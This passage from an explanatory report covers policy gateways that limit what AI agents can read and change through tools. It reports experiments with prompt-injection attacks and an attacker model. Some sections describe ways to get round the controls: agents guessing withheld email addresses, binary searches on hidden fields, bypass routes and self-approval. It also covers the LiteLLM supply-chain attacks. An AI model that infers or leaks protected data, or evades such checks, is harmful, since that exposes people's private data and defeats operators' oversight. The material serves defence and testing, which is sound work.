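The agent asks for up to 1,000 open issues. The company has 3,000, of which 240 are in Payments. With the credential alone, the agent would receive 1,000 issues with 10 fields each, or 10,000 values. The gateway restricts the request to the Payments project, lowers the limit to 100 and removes seven fields, so the agent receives 300 values. It can fetch the other 140 issues in two more calls, because the limit applies to each response.

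Adding the condition is easy to get wrong. If the agent searches for issues that are "open OR urgent" and the gateway appends "AND project = Payments", Jira would return every open issue in the company plus the urgent ones in Payments, because it applies AND before OR. The gateway has to put the agent's whole condition in brackets first. Millstone and colleagues require the gateway to refuse the call if it can't verify that the two conditions will be joined correctly.

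A filtered response can also mislead the agent. If someone asks how many open issues the company has, the agent may count only the issues in the response and report that number as the total. The gateway could mark the results as incomplete, but in some cases that would reveal that there are records the agent shouldn't know about.

### When the gateway doesn't know the fields

A gateway rule that removes an email address from a response has to name the field that contains it. MCP had no standard way for tools to declare the structure of their output until mid-2025, and most tools still don't declare it. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers, of which 234, or about 13%, had an output schema.

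The operator can change the server to declare a schema, or have software in front of the server supply one. Someone then has to update the schema whenever the structure of the server's results changes. The rules should list the fields to keep instead of those to remove, so that a new field from the vendor stays hidden until someone has reviewed it.

Free text is harder to filter. A gateway can search an issue's description for anything that looks like a password or an access key and mask it, but it will miss secrets in an unfamiliar format. Millstone and colleagues promise only best-effort masking. If an agent doesn't need the description, removing the whole field is safer.

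A gateway that removes a field from an agent's write request may erase stored data. Leaving out the priority field keeps the current priority in a partial update, but may erase it in an update that replaces the whole record. The gateway should therefore drop a field only if the tool's documentation or a test shows that the stored value survives, and refuse the call otherwise. It should also tell the user about the change, because the user may otherwise believe that the original request went through.

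### Results from 3,621 trials

Millstone and colleagues tested the prototype on 71 tasks with imitation Jira and ServiceNow servers. ServiceNow is a system for managing support requests and other office workflows. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. They combined models and safeguards in 17 ways and ran every task three times under each combination, for a total of 3,621 trials.

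A run counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change took effect. A model also judged whether the agent had done the requested work. A result counted as "safe and useful" only if the agent did the allowed work, no failure was recorded, and the answer didn't hint at protected facts.

| Outcome, all four models | No data-handling rules | Rules in the prompt | Prompt rules and gateway |
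|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the agent | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt rules made the agents disclose much less protected data in their answers but had little effect on what they read or changed. Much of the gateway's advantage in the top row comes from counting a failure as soon as protected data reaches the agent, which a prompt can't prevent. If only the final answer counts, the improvement is smaller, from 3.7% to 0.2%. But an agent can also pass on data through a later tool call, so it is reasonable to count what it reads.

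The raw drop of 57.4 points also gives more weight to scenarios with many similar tasks. The 71 tasks come from 35 scenarios, and the largest has 12 tasks. The researchers also compared matching tasks and gave each scenario equal weight, which produced a better estimate of the gateway's effect on these scenarios: a reduction of 41.2 points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

Task fulfilment fell because the rules prohibited some of the requested work. The gateway was supposed to refuse ten tasks and hold two, and the agents fulfilled none of those. They fulfilled about 73% of the other 59. Only five tasks were supposed to pass unchanged, so the test can't show how often the gateway would interfere with ordinary work.

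In 20 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an attacker and adapted its requests to the agent's replies for up to 15 turns. It caused a recorded failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with prompt rules alone, and in 2 of 227 when the gateway was added.

The researchers added the controls in steps to find out which ones mattered, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the prompt rules. The controls in the first step could refuse calls, narrow searches and filter out whole records.

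| Controls | No recorded failure | Task fulfilled | Safe and useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls and records | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| Plus removal of fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Plus masking of fields and limits on writes | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Plus masking of patterns in free text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

More than half of the trials failed when the gateway controlled only calls and whole records, because a permitted record can contain a secret. The last step may have worked better in these trials than it would in a real company, where people write passwords in places a test designer wouldn't think of.

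The researchers also tried a separate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that reviewed each of the agent's messages and could replace it. Sonnet had a recorded failure in 58.6% of trials with this reviewer and 0.0% with the gateway. The share of trials that were both safe and useful was 19.7% with the reviewer and 63.0% with the gateway. The reviewer received only the agent's text, after the tools had run, so it couldn't keep data from the agent or undo a change. It also needed 930 extra model calls. A reviewer that checks tool calls before they run, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, might do better, but the experiment didn't include one.

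A fault in the test setup affected 116 trials behind the main comparison. After the gateway joined the agent's search condition to the policy's, the imitation server failed to evaluate the combined condition properly, which broadened the search in 65 of those trials. Leaving out all 116 changes the estimated reduction only from 41.2 to 40.5 points. Another 39 of the 3,621 trials never finished. If every missing security result had counted against the gateway, the reduction would be 33.8 points.

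### What the agents worked out anyway

In four of the 1,065 trials with the full gateway, the agent's answer contained an exact email address that the gateway had withheld. The gateway had applied its rules correctly, but the agent worked out the address from the person's visible name and the company's usual address format, sometimes while explaining why it would not reveal it. An operator would have to either hide the name or the format as well, or accept that such an address is easy to guess.

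In another trial, the agent got information from the number of search results. It couldn't see the email field but could search by it. A search for "@partner" returned two matches, and searches for "yara" and "singh" returned one each. The automatic record showed no failure because the field itself never reached the agent.

An agent that can't see an employee's salary can use the same method to find it, if the agent can search for that employee with a salary above a chosen amount. Each search returns one record or none, so choosing the midpoint each time halves the range of possible salaries. If the salary is a whole number of dollars up to $200,000, 18 searches are enough to find it exactly.

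The simplest defence is to refuse searches by fields that the agent can't read. The gateway can still use a hidden field in its own conditions, for example to show only the caller's team, as long as the agent can't choose the value. When a task needs to search by a hidden field, the gateway can round the counts, refuse to answer about very small groups, or limit the number of searches. Millstone and colleagues suggest similar defences but didn't test them.

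### Rules that depend on earlier calls

To limit the number of searches, the gateway must keep a record of the agent's earlier calls. With a limit of five searches, the agent in the salary example could only narrow the salary to a range $6,250 wide. Spending caps also require a record of earlier calls. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on the combined effect of many calls as one of the main gaps in current systems for authorizing agents.

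Cedar evaluates each call separately, so it can't express such a limit on its own. AWS therefore released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). AgentCore supports Dogwood. One sample rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* forbids a transfer if it would bring the session's total for the past five minutes to 3,000 or more. If an agent attempts three transfers of 1,000 within five minutes, the rule blocks the third.

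Other rules restrict the order of calls. For example, a rule can let an agent transfer money only to an account it looked up earlier in the session, which keeps it from using an account number that it made up or found in an injected instruction. The lookup should cover only approved accounts, or an attacker could have the agent look up the attacker's account first. A rule can also stop an agent from contacting outsiders once it has read confidential data, which prevents the lethal trifecta from being completed in that session.

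Rules that cap a running total can fail when calls arrive at the same time. InfoQ describes an agent with a $5,000 cap that requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule counts only completed transfers, the total is still zero at each check, so it allows all three, for $6,000. Counting requested transfers instead would block the third. An approved transfer that later fails would then still use up part of the cap, but that is a smaller problem.

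AWS's sample rule for single-use approvals seems to have the same weakness. It treats an approval as used only after a transfer completes, so two transfers sent together after one approval could both go through. It's safer for the payment system to mark the approval as used in the same step that moves the money.

The caller can also reset the count. In AgentCore, the caller supplies the session identifier, and the totals restart with each new session. AWS warns that these limits therefore can't stop a determined caller. A firm spending cap has to apply to the agent's account across all sessions, and it is often best set at the payment provider, if the provider offers one.

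Dogwood's rules also take more work to run and maintain. The gateway needs a complete and trustworthy log of past calls, which is itself sensitive, and checking a rule can take longer as the log grows. The tools that analyse Cedar rules mathematically don't work on conditions about earlier calls. It makes sense to use Dogwood only for limits that depend on earlier calls and to write everything else in plain Cedar.

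### Holding a call for approval

Some calls need a person's approval. A sample policy from Millstone and colleagues holds any change to a highest-priority Jira issue for up to an hour while the lead engineer on call decides whether to allow it. Until then, the agent is told only that the call is pending, and nothing reaches Jira.

The approver has to see and approve exactly what the gateway will send. The gateway should therefore store the whole call, including the agent's identity and every argument, and release that stored copy unchanged. Otherwise someone could have one action approved and another carried out, as in InfoQ's sample gateway for infrastructure changes. The agent must have no access to the channel where the decision arrives, because with write access it could approve its own calls. If nobody decides before the deadline, the gateway should refuse the call.

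An approval must also work only once. If the gateway crashes just after sending an approved refund, it may have no record on restart of whether the refund went through. Some tools accept a unique key with each request and ignore a second request with the same key, so the gateway can safely resend the refund with its original key. With other tools, someone should check whether the first request went through before the gateway resends it.

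Circumstances can also change in an hour. Another employee may have already refunded the order, or the agent may have lost its permission, so the gateway should check the stored call against the current rules and data before releasing it.

The prototype from Millstone and colleagues holds a call and sends nothing, but it doesn't store every detail and can't release the call after approval. Redpanda's production version does both, according to the paper, but the experiment didn't cover it. Millstone and colleagues also advise reviewing the rules if the number of held calls rises, since approval fatigue would make the approvals worthless.

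### Rules written for a single task

The rules so far cover everything an agent does over weeks or months, so an agent that needs to comment on issues for one task can also comment during a task that only requires reading. Several research systems write narrower rules for each task.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the permissions that a service already offers through OAuth. The agent submits a plan of its tool calls. A solver then finds the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan, and the user approves any that are new. This added 1–6% to the agent's running time. When the researchers asked language models to pick the permissions instead, commercial models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open-source models 20–34%.

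In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope's confirmation rate was between 18% and 60%, depending on the type of user. At the higher rate, many people would probably approve requests without reading them. MiniScope also can't restrict an agent more finely than the service's own permissions allow, so if the user has approved sending email, an injected instruction can make the agent send email to anyone.

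There may also be no single smallest set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that two permissions can both be minimal without either containing the other. For example, an agent may need to read calendar events, but the service may offer that access only bundled with either contacts or documents. A solver can pick one by formula, but someone has to decide whether contacts or documents are more sensitive.

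*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses rules that cover arguments as well as tools. A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver compares each proposed change with the current rules. Changes that only narrow the rules take effect immediately, but any change that would allow a new call needs approval.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, so the model that writes the rules proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. This change requires approval. Once the agent has the user's Slack name, the rules allow it to message only that user. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even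 if this misleads the model that writes the rules, the agent can't send the email without another approval.

In a May 2026 revision of the paper, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second test, ASB. These figures assume a careless user who approves every expansion. On AgentDojo, careful human review reduced successful attacks to zero, and only 6% of proposed changes needed approval. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o, which is now old. Claude Sonnet 4 was harder to attack even without Progent, which reduced its rate of successful attacks from 6.8% to 0.5%.

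*Authority Is Not a String*, a September 2026 paper on coding agents, describes a system that sets the maximum permissions for a task before the agent reads any files or tool output, and never expands them later. Text planted in those sources therefore can't influence the permissions. Helper agents can receive only part of those permissions. But the system has to predict what the task will need, which a coding agent often learns only by reading the code.

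PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, goes further and works out the exact calls a request implies. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Chase's server receives the wording of the request and derives the payment it should expect. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a $100 payment to Citi and asks the user about anything else, even a $101 payment.

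Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing the amount or the recipient. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. It let all 100 tasks run without extra questions when the requests spelled out every detail, but only 71 with people's original wording. Requests such as "add her to the necessary channels" don't specify the channels, so the user has to name them. Each server also needs a language model to interpret the request, which costs $0.002 to $0.038 per task.

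All four systems are still research prototypes, and most vendors of coarse tools won't build PAuth into their servers soon. But a gateway can run the same kind of check in front of a tool, and the benefit of narrow task rules doesn't depend on one method. In a local experiment, *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compared broad credentials with three kinds of task-specific limit after an agent had read an attacker's text. The broad credentials let through 1,649 of the sampled out-of-scope requests, and the task-specific limits let through none. The researchers supplied the correct limits themselves, and in a second test on AgentDojo the agents completed few of their tasks.

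Generated rules will sometimes be wrong, so it's best to use them as the agent's rules, within limits that the data owner has written by hand. A generated rule that is too strict interrupts a task, but one that is too loose can't allow more than the owner permits. For the domain agent, the owner could permit two operations on names under example.com, and a generated rule could narrow this to adding shop.example.com once.

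## Testing the limits and keeping them in force

As configured, the domain agent can now only add and remove names under example.com in production. Whoever signs off the arrangement should test this by making calls, because a gateway may not enforce its configured permissions. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* reports a case in LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to AI models from about 140 providers. Check Point Research found that users with minimal privileges could reach the functions that control the gateway's configuration and then overwrite the administrator's credentials. It advises operators to confirm that users with limited roles really are limited.

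### Calls that must pass and calls that must fail

The tester should work in a disposable hosting account, because any deletion the gateway fails to block will really happen. The account's environments should have the same names as the real ones, and the gateway's rules should match the live rules except for the identifiers.

Each allowed operation needs one test call that must pass and several that must fail. The call that must pass should be run first, because a broken gateway that refuses everything would otherwise seem secure.

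| Test call | Expected result | What the opposite result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The domain agent adds shop.example.com to production | Pass | The refusals below may have an unrelated cause |
| It adds the same name to staging | Refuse | The rule ignores the resource |
| It deletes a throwaway volume in production | Refuse | The rule or the connector ignores the operation |
| It adds badexample.com to production | Refuse | The pattern for names is too loose |
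| Another agent sends the first call with its own valid token | Refuse | All agents share one set of permissions |
| Someone sends the first call with an invented token | Refuse | The gateway doesn't verify identity |
| The domain agent sends a permitted and a forbidden operation in one request | Refuse | The connector reads only part of the request |

After each refusal, the tester should use an administrator's account to check that nothing happened in the tool, because an error message doesn't prove it. The log should also give the expected reason for the refusal. If the gateway refused the staging call because the token had expired, the test doesn't show whether the rule for environments works.

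The invented token is worth trying because LiteLLM would have failed that test. According to CyberExperts, versions before 1.84.0 could respond to a failed key check by treating the caller as an authenticated user with an empty identity. Any made-up token could then open a session with the MCP tools behind the gateway. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) confirmed that this worked on hundreds of internet-exposed gateways. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September.

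With 40 operations and 6 environments, a script can try all 240 pairs in the disposable account. Two should pass and 238 should fail. Arguments have far too many possible values to try them all, so the tester has to choose a sample. The tester could get ideas for difficult cases from the test data that Millstone and colleagues released.

### Trying to get around the gateway

The tester should also try to reach the tool directly. The network route and the credential each need their own test.

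The tester checks the route by putting a valid credential for the disposable account on the agent's machine and calling the tool from there, under the agent's system account. The network should block the connection. The tester checks the credential by sending the agent's gateway token to the tool from a machine with open internet access. The tool should reject the token. Sending the gateway token from the agent's machine would test both barriers at once, so a failed attempt would show only that at least one of them works.

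The agent may be able to reach the tool by another route, such as an older API address, the tool's website or an IPv6 connection that the network rules don't cover. It may also be able to make the call through a second agent or a deployment job. The tester should try each of these routes, and repeat the tests whenever someone changes the network or rebuilds the agent's machine.

### Stopping the policy engine and revoking access

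Next, the tester stops the policy engine and repeats the call that should normally pass. The gateway must refuse it. It must also refuse the call if the engine answers too late or returns something unreadable. Separate code may handle these cases, so the tester should test each one. If the gateway stores earlier decisions, it may keep allowing a recent call while refusing a new one, so the tester should try both. When the engine is running again, the permitted call should work.

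A tester can time a revocation by having the agent make a harmless read every second, revoking its access, and noting when the last read succeeds. If the gateway accepts signed tokens until they expire, a ten-minute token revoked just after issue could allow almost 600 more reads. The operator should decide beforehand how long a delay is acceptable. The gateway's own credential for the tool and any tokens obtained by exchange need separate tests.

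Surapani and colleagues describe a useful version of this test. A user lets an agent query a database for an hour but cancels after 45 minutes. Queries made before the cancellation must succeed, and one made at minute 50 must fail, even if the agent has kept a copy of its credential. The tester must also check what happens to a query that is already running when the user cancels.

### What 300 clean trials show

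Suppose a tester sends 300 different forbidden requests and the gateway refuses all of them. If each request had a 1% chance of getting through, the chance of 300 refusals would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. That is less than 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the gateway's failure rate is below about 1%.

Dividing 3 by the number of trials, if none failed, gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, but the tester should find and fix the cause before worrying about the rate.

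The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. A gateway's rules are ordinary code, so sending the same request 300 times gives the same answer every time and counts as roughly one trial. Thirty different requests with ten trivial variations each are closer to 30 trials, which would show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

The result also covers only the kind of request in the sample. If all 300 requests named the wrong environment, the result doesn't cover a GraphQL request with a misleading label. An attacker will also keep looking for a kind of request that works, rather than choosing at random. Sampling is most useful where nobody can list every case. For example, a tester could plant 300 invented access keys in issue descriptions to check how reliably the gateway masks them. Even then, the result would apply only to keys in similar formats, placed in similar text.

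### Measuring more than blocked attacks

A gateway that refuses everything stops every attack but makes the agent useless. In a September 2026 review drawing on 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues say tests should report both the attacks a system stops and the legitimate calls it refuses, known as false denials. They note that studies almost always omit false denials. They would also measure the burden on users, the delay and the quality of the audit trail.

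An operator can collect most of these figures from a supervised trial. If the agent makes 500 legitimate calls and the gateway refuses 10, the false denial rate is 2%. The number of approval requests per task roughly indicates the burden on users. The slowest 1% of calls matter as well as the median delay, because a task with 100 calls will probably include one of them. To judge the audit trail, someone who didn't build the system can pick 20 actions and try to trace each to a named person using only the logs.

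The review sets out seven requirements for authorizing agents. A system should trace every action to a person, make delegation explicit, narrow permissions at each handover, limit what an agent can combine from separate sources, end access when the task ends, check each call independently of the model, and keep logs that nobody can alter undetected.

Safeguards are weakest at limiting how an agent combines information. Two of the reviewers rated ten families of safeguards, and only information flow control and records that trace where data came from got even a "partial" rating for this limit. The ratings describe the published research and don't come from tests of deployed systems. Even rules about earlier calls, such as those in AWS's Dogwood, don't measure what an agent could infer from a calendar, a mailbox and a contact list together.

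The review also has a sign-off checklist of eight questions, which must be answered with evidence such as a rule, a log excerpt or a test result. Surapani and colleagues think most deployments would fail two of them. One is whether any permission depends on the model being truthful about its intentions. The other is whether two permitted tools could together disclose more than the task requires, and whether anything prevents it.

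Organisations also seem to find it difficult to trace agents' actions to people. In a 2026 survey cited in the review, only 28% could do so in all their environments. The survey came from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Strata, which sells identity software and benefits if the problem looks widespread. Surapani and colleagues advise treating such figures as indicative.

### How failures appear in the logs

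Some failures leave no trace in the gateway's log, so the operator has to compare it with the tool's.

| Failure | Gateway's log | Tool's log |
|---|---|---|
| A rule is too loose | An allowed call outside the task's list | The same call |
| A rule is too strict | Repeated refusals during ordinary work | Nothing |
| The connector misreads a request | A permitted operation | A different operation |
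| The agent bypasses the gateway | Nothing | A call with no matching gateway entry |
| Someone uses the gateway's stolen credential | Nothing | Calls from an unfamiliar address |
| The policy engine stops and the gateway stays closed | Refusals that give an engine error as the reason | Nothing |
| The policy engine stops and the gateway lets calls through | Allowed calls with no rule named | The same calls |
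| A revocation hasn't taken effect | Allowed calls after the time of revocation | The same calls |

If the gateway attaches a unique number to each request and the tool records it, a nightly script can match the two logs. If the gateway forwarded 1,240 calls in a day but the tool recorded 1,243 from the gateway's account, someone should investigate the three extra calls the next morning. If the tool doesn't store the number, the script can match on time, operation and resource, although this will produce some false alarms.

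The tests above should produce most of these patterns, so the tester can save the entries as examples and check that the alerts work.

Surapani and colleagues also suggest recording the task behind each call and the tool output that influenced later decisions. This extra detail helps investigators but makes the log more sensitive. LiteLLM has seen cases of Claude Code putting a user's GitHub token in a response body, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A gateway that logs whole responses would store that token.

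### The LiteLLM compromises

A gateway holds many credentials in one place, which makes it an attractive target. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) is the company's account of the first attack. On 24 March, attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry for Python software. The packages searched the machine for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. They encrypted what they found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that looked official but didn't belong to LiteLLM. The company told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen. Users of its official container image were safe because that image specified exact versions of its components.

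LiteLLM wrote that the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's incident report (2026) gives the time from upload to quarantine as 2 hours and 32 minutes, which is probably more reliable because PyPI runs the registry. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads, but one company's automated builds can account for many of them. Help Net Security reports that researchers later linked an archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains. The recruiting company Mercor said it was one of thousands of affected firms, according to The Record.

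The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build system. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) lists three causes: all build steps shared one environment, the permanent credentials for publishing releases were stored there, and the build installed Trivy without pinning its version. A compromised copy of the scanner could therefore read the publishing credentials. According to Akamai, Trivy's attackers had used a token stolen three weeks earlier.

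LiteLLM then separated its build steps, moved to short-lived publishing credentials and began signing its container images. But on 21 October, its release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The signature was genuine, so checking it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces this second attack to a master key that LiteLLM had committed to a public repository in May. The key gave access to an internal platform for running agents. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key.

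The agents on that platform needed to open pull requests, so LiteLLM had given the platform the GitHub token of the organisation's owner, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the key to get that token and with it control of every repository. The attacker then ran build jobs that stole the tokens of two engineers, and used one token to trigger the release and another to approve it. The attacker used a third account to delete records of the build jobs, which left investigators with fewer logs. A copy of the logs in a separate account would have survived.

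If the platform's account had only been able to propose changes, the attacker could not have taken over the repositories this way. The attacker might still have been able to propose malicious code, but a reviewer could have rejected it.

### Limiting the damage from a captured gateway

Attackers can also break into a running gateway. In April, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in the code that checks callers' keys. The code put the supplied key directly into a database query, so a specially written key could change the query. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) warns that an attacker with no account could read the gateway's database and gain access to the credentials it managed. CISA listed the flaw as exploited on 8 May, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208 (GCVE-0-2026-42208)* (2026). Attackers can enter some gateways without exploiting a software flaw. Shriki's team at Wiz, which sells cloud security,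 scanned about 3,000 public LiteLLM gateways and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication.

An attacker who controls a gateway can ignore its rules, so the only remaining limits are those the tool applies to the gateway's credential. In the hosting example, an account-wide token would give the attacker all 240 pairs of operation and environment, and a production token would give 40. This is the best reason to put the narrowest available account behind the gateway, even when the rules seem to make it unnecessary.

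Using separate gateways for tools of different sensitivity also limits the damage if one gateway is compromised. One might serve the issue tracker and documentation, and another the production hosting and payments. They need different administrators and credentials, and it's best to upgrade them on different days so that a malicious release doesn't compromise both at once.

Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use what they copy. Martin reports that in the October attack, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the malicious package appeared. A one-hour credential stolen in the first hour would have expired by then. But the malicious code ran whenever Python started, so it could have collected new credentials for as long as it remained on the machine.

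Operators can avoid many malicious releases by waiting. PyPI recommends pinning exact versions and refusing packages less than about three days old, with an exception for security updates. Both LiteLLM attacks were over within three hours. Restricting outbound connections from the gateway's machine also helps, because a gateway needs to contact only its tools and a few supporting services. This restriction would have blocked the connection to the fake LiteLLM address in March.

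### When the gateway stops

A gateway that correctly refuses calls when something breaks can stop every agent at once. LiteLLM describes a bug in which the gateway closed connections that other parts of the program were still using, causing requests to model providers to fail. The bug appeared only when a stored connection expired, by default after 10 minutes, or when the store reached 200 entries. A five-minute test with light traffic would have missed it, so a test of a new version should run longer than the gateway's longest timer.

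A second copy of the gateway protects against a failed machine but probably not against a bug, since both copies run the same code. The operator should keep the previous version ready, unless it has a known security flaw, and decide in advance which tasks people will do by hand. Without such a plan, someone under pressure may give the agents direct credentials for the tool, and those credentials may still be there months later.

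### Keeping permissions current

Permissions that were right at sign-off can become too broad as tasks change. To trim them, the operator compares each agent account's permissions with the ones the agent has used, according to the logs. Suppose the digest agent has an editor account covering 12 projects but, in 90 days of logs, edited only one of them. The operator can then remove its permission to edit the other 11.

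The logs have to cover at least one full cycle of the agent's least frequent task. A 30-day log could miss a report that runs every quarter. The agent may also have used permissions it didn't need, because it chose a more powerful tool than the task required or followed an injected instruction. The operator should therefore also check the list of what the task needs. It's best to remove excess permissions in the tool first, and then in the gateway.

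When a vendor changes a tool, a gateway that refuses by default will block any new operation, but a new argument can change what a permitted operation does. If the hosting company added a "replace existing" option to "add domain", an agent could use it to take over a name already in use. The connector should refuse arguments it doesn't recognise. A scheduled job can download the tool's schema and alert someone when it changes. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool or a tool's schema changes.

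Each new version of the gateway needs the full set of tests again. Before LiteLLM's *v1.101.0rc1*, a key with no permission for any agent could still list all of them; the new version returns an empty list. That upgrade tightened access, but upgrades can also break things. FutureSearch found that version 1.83.10 had disrupted its billing, so it had to pay for its customers' use of AI models from 4 to 10 June. Dholakia and Jaffer had recommended that version in *Security Update* to fix the flaw in the key check. Postponing the upgrade would have been worse, but testing billing in staging could have caught the problem.

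To replace a credential, the operator issues a new one, switches the gateway to it, revokes the old one and then checks that the old one fails. LiteLLM's team had flagged the leaked master key for revocation in May, but the key still worked afterwards, which a single test call would have shown.

Exceptions need an owner and an end date. LiteLLM normally required an account tied to a particular device to approve a release. In the week of the October attack, it had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release, according to The Vanguard USA. Two stolen tokens were then enough to do both. A monthly review would have come too late, so exceptions to the most important safeguards should expire within hours or days.

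When an operator retires an agent, they close its accounts, revoke its tokens and delete its gateway rules, along with any schedule or web address that can start it. The tester then repeats the call that used to succeed, once through the gateway and once directly to the tool with the agent's old credentials. The gateway and the tool should both reject it.
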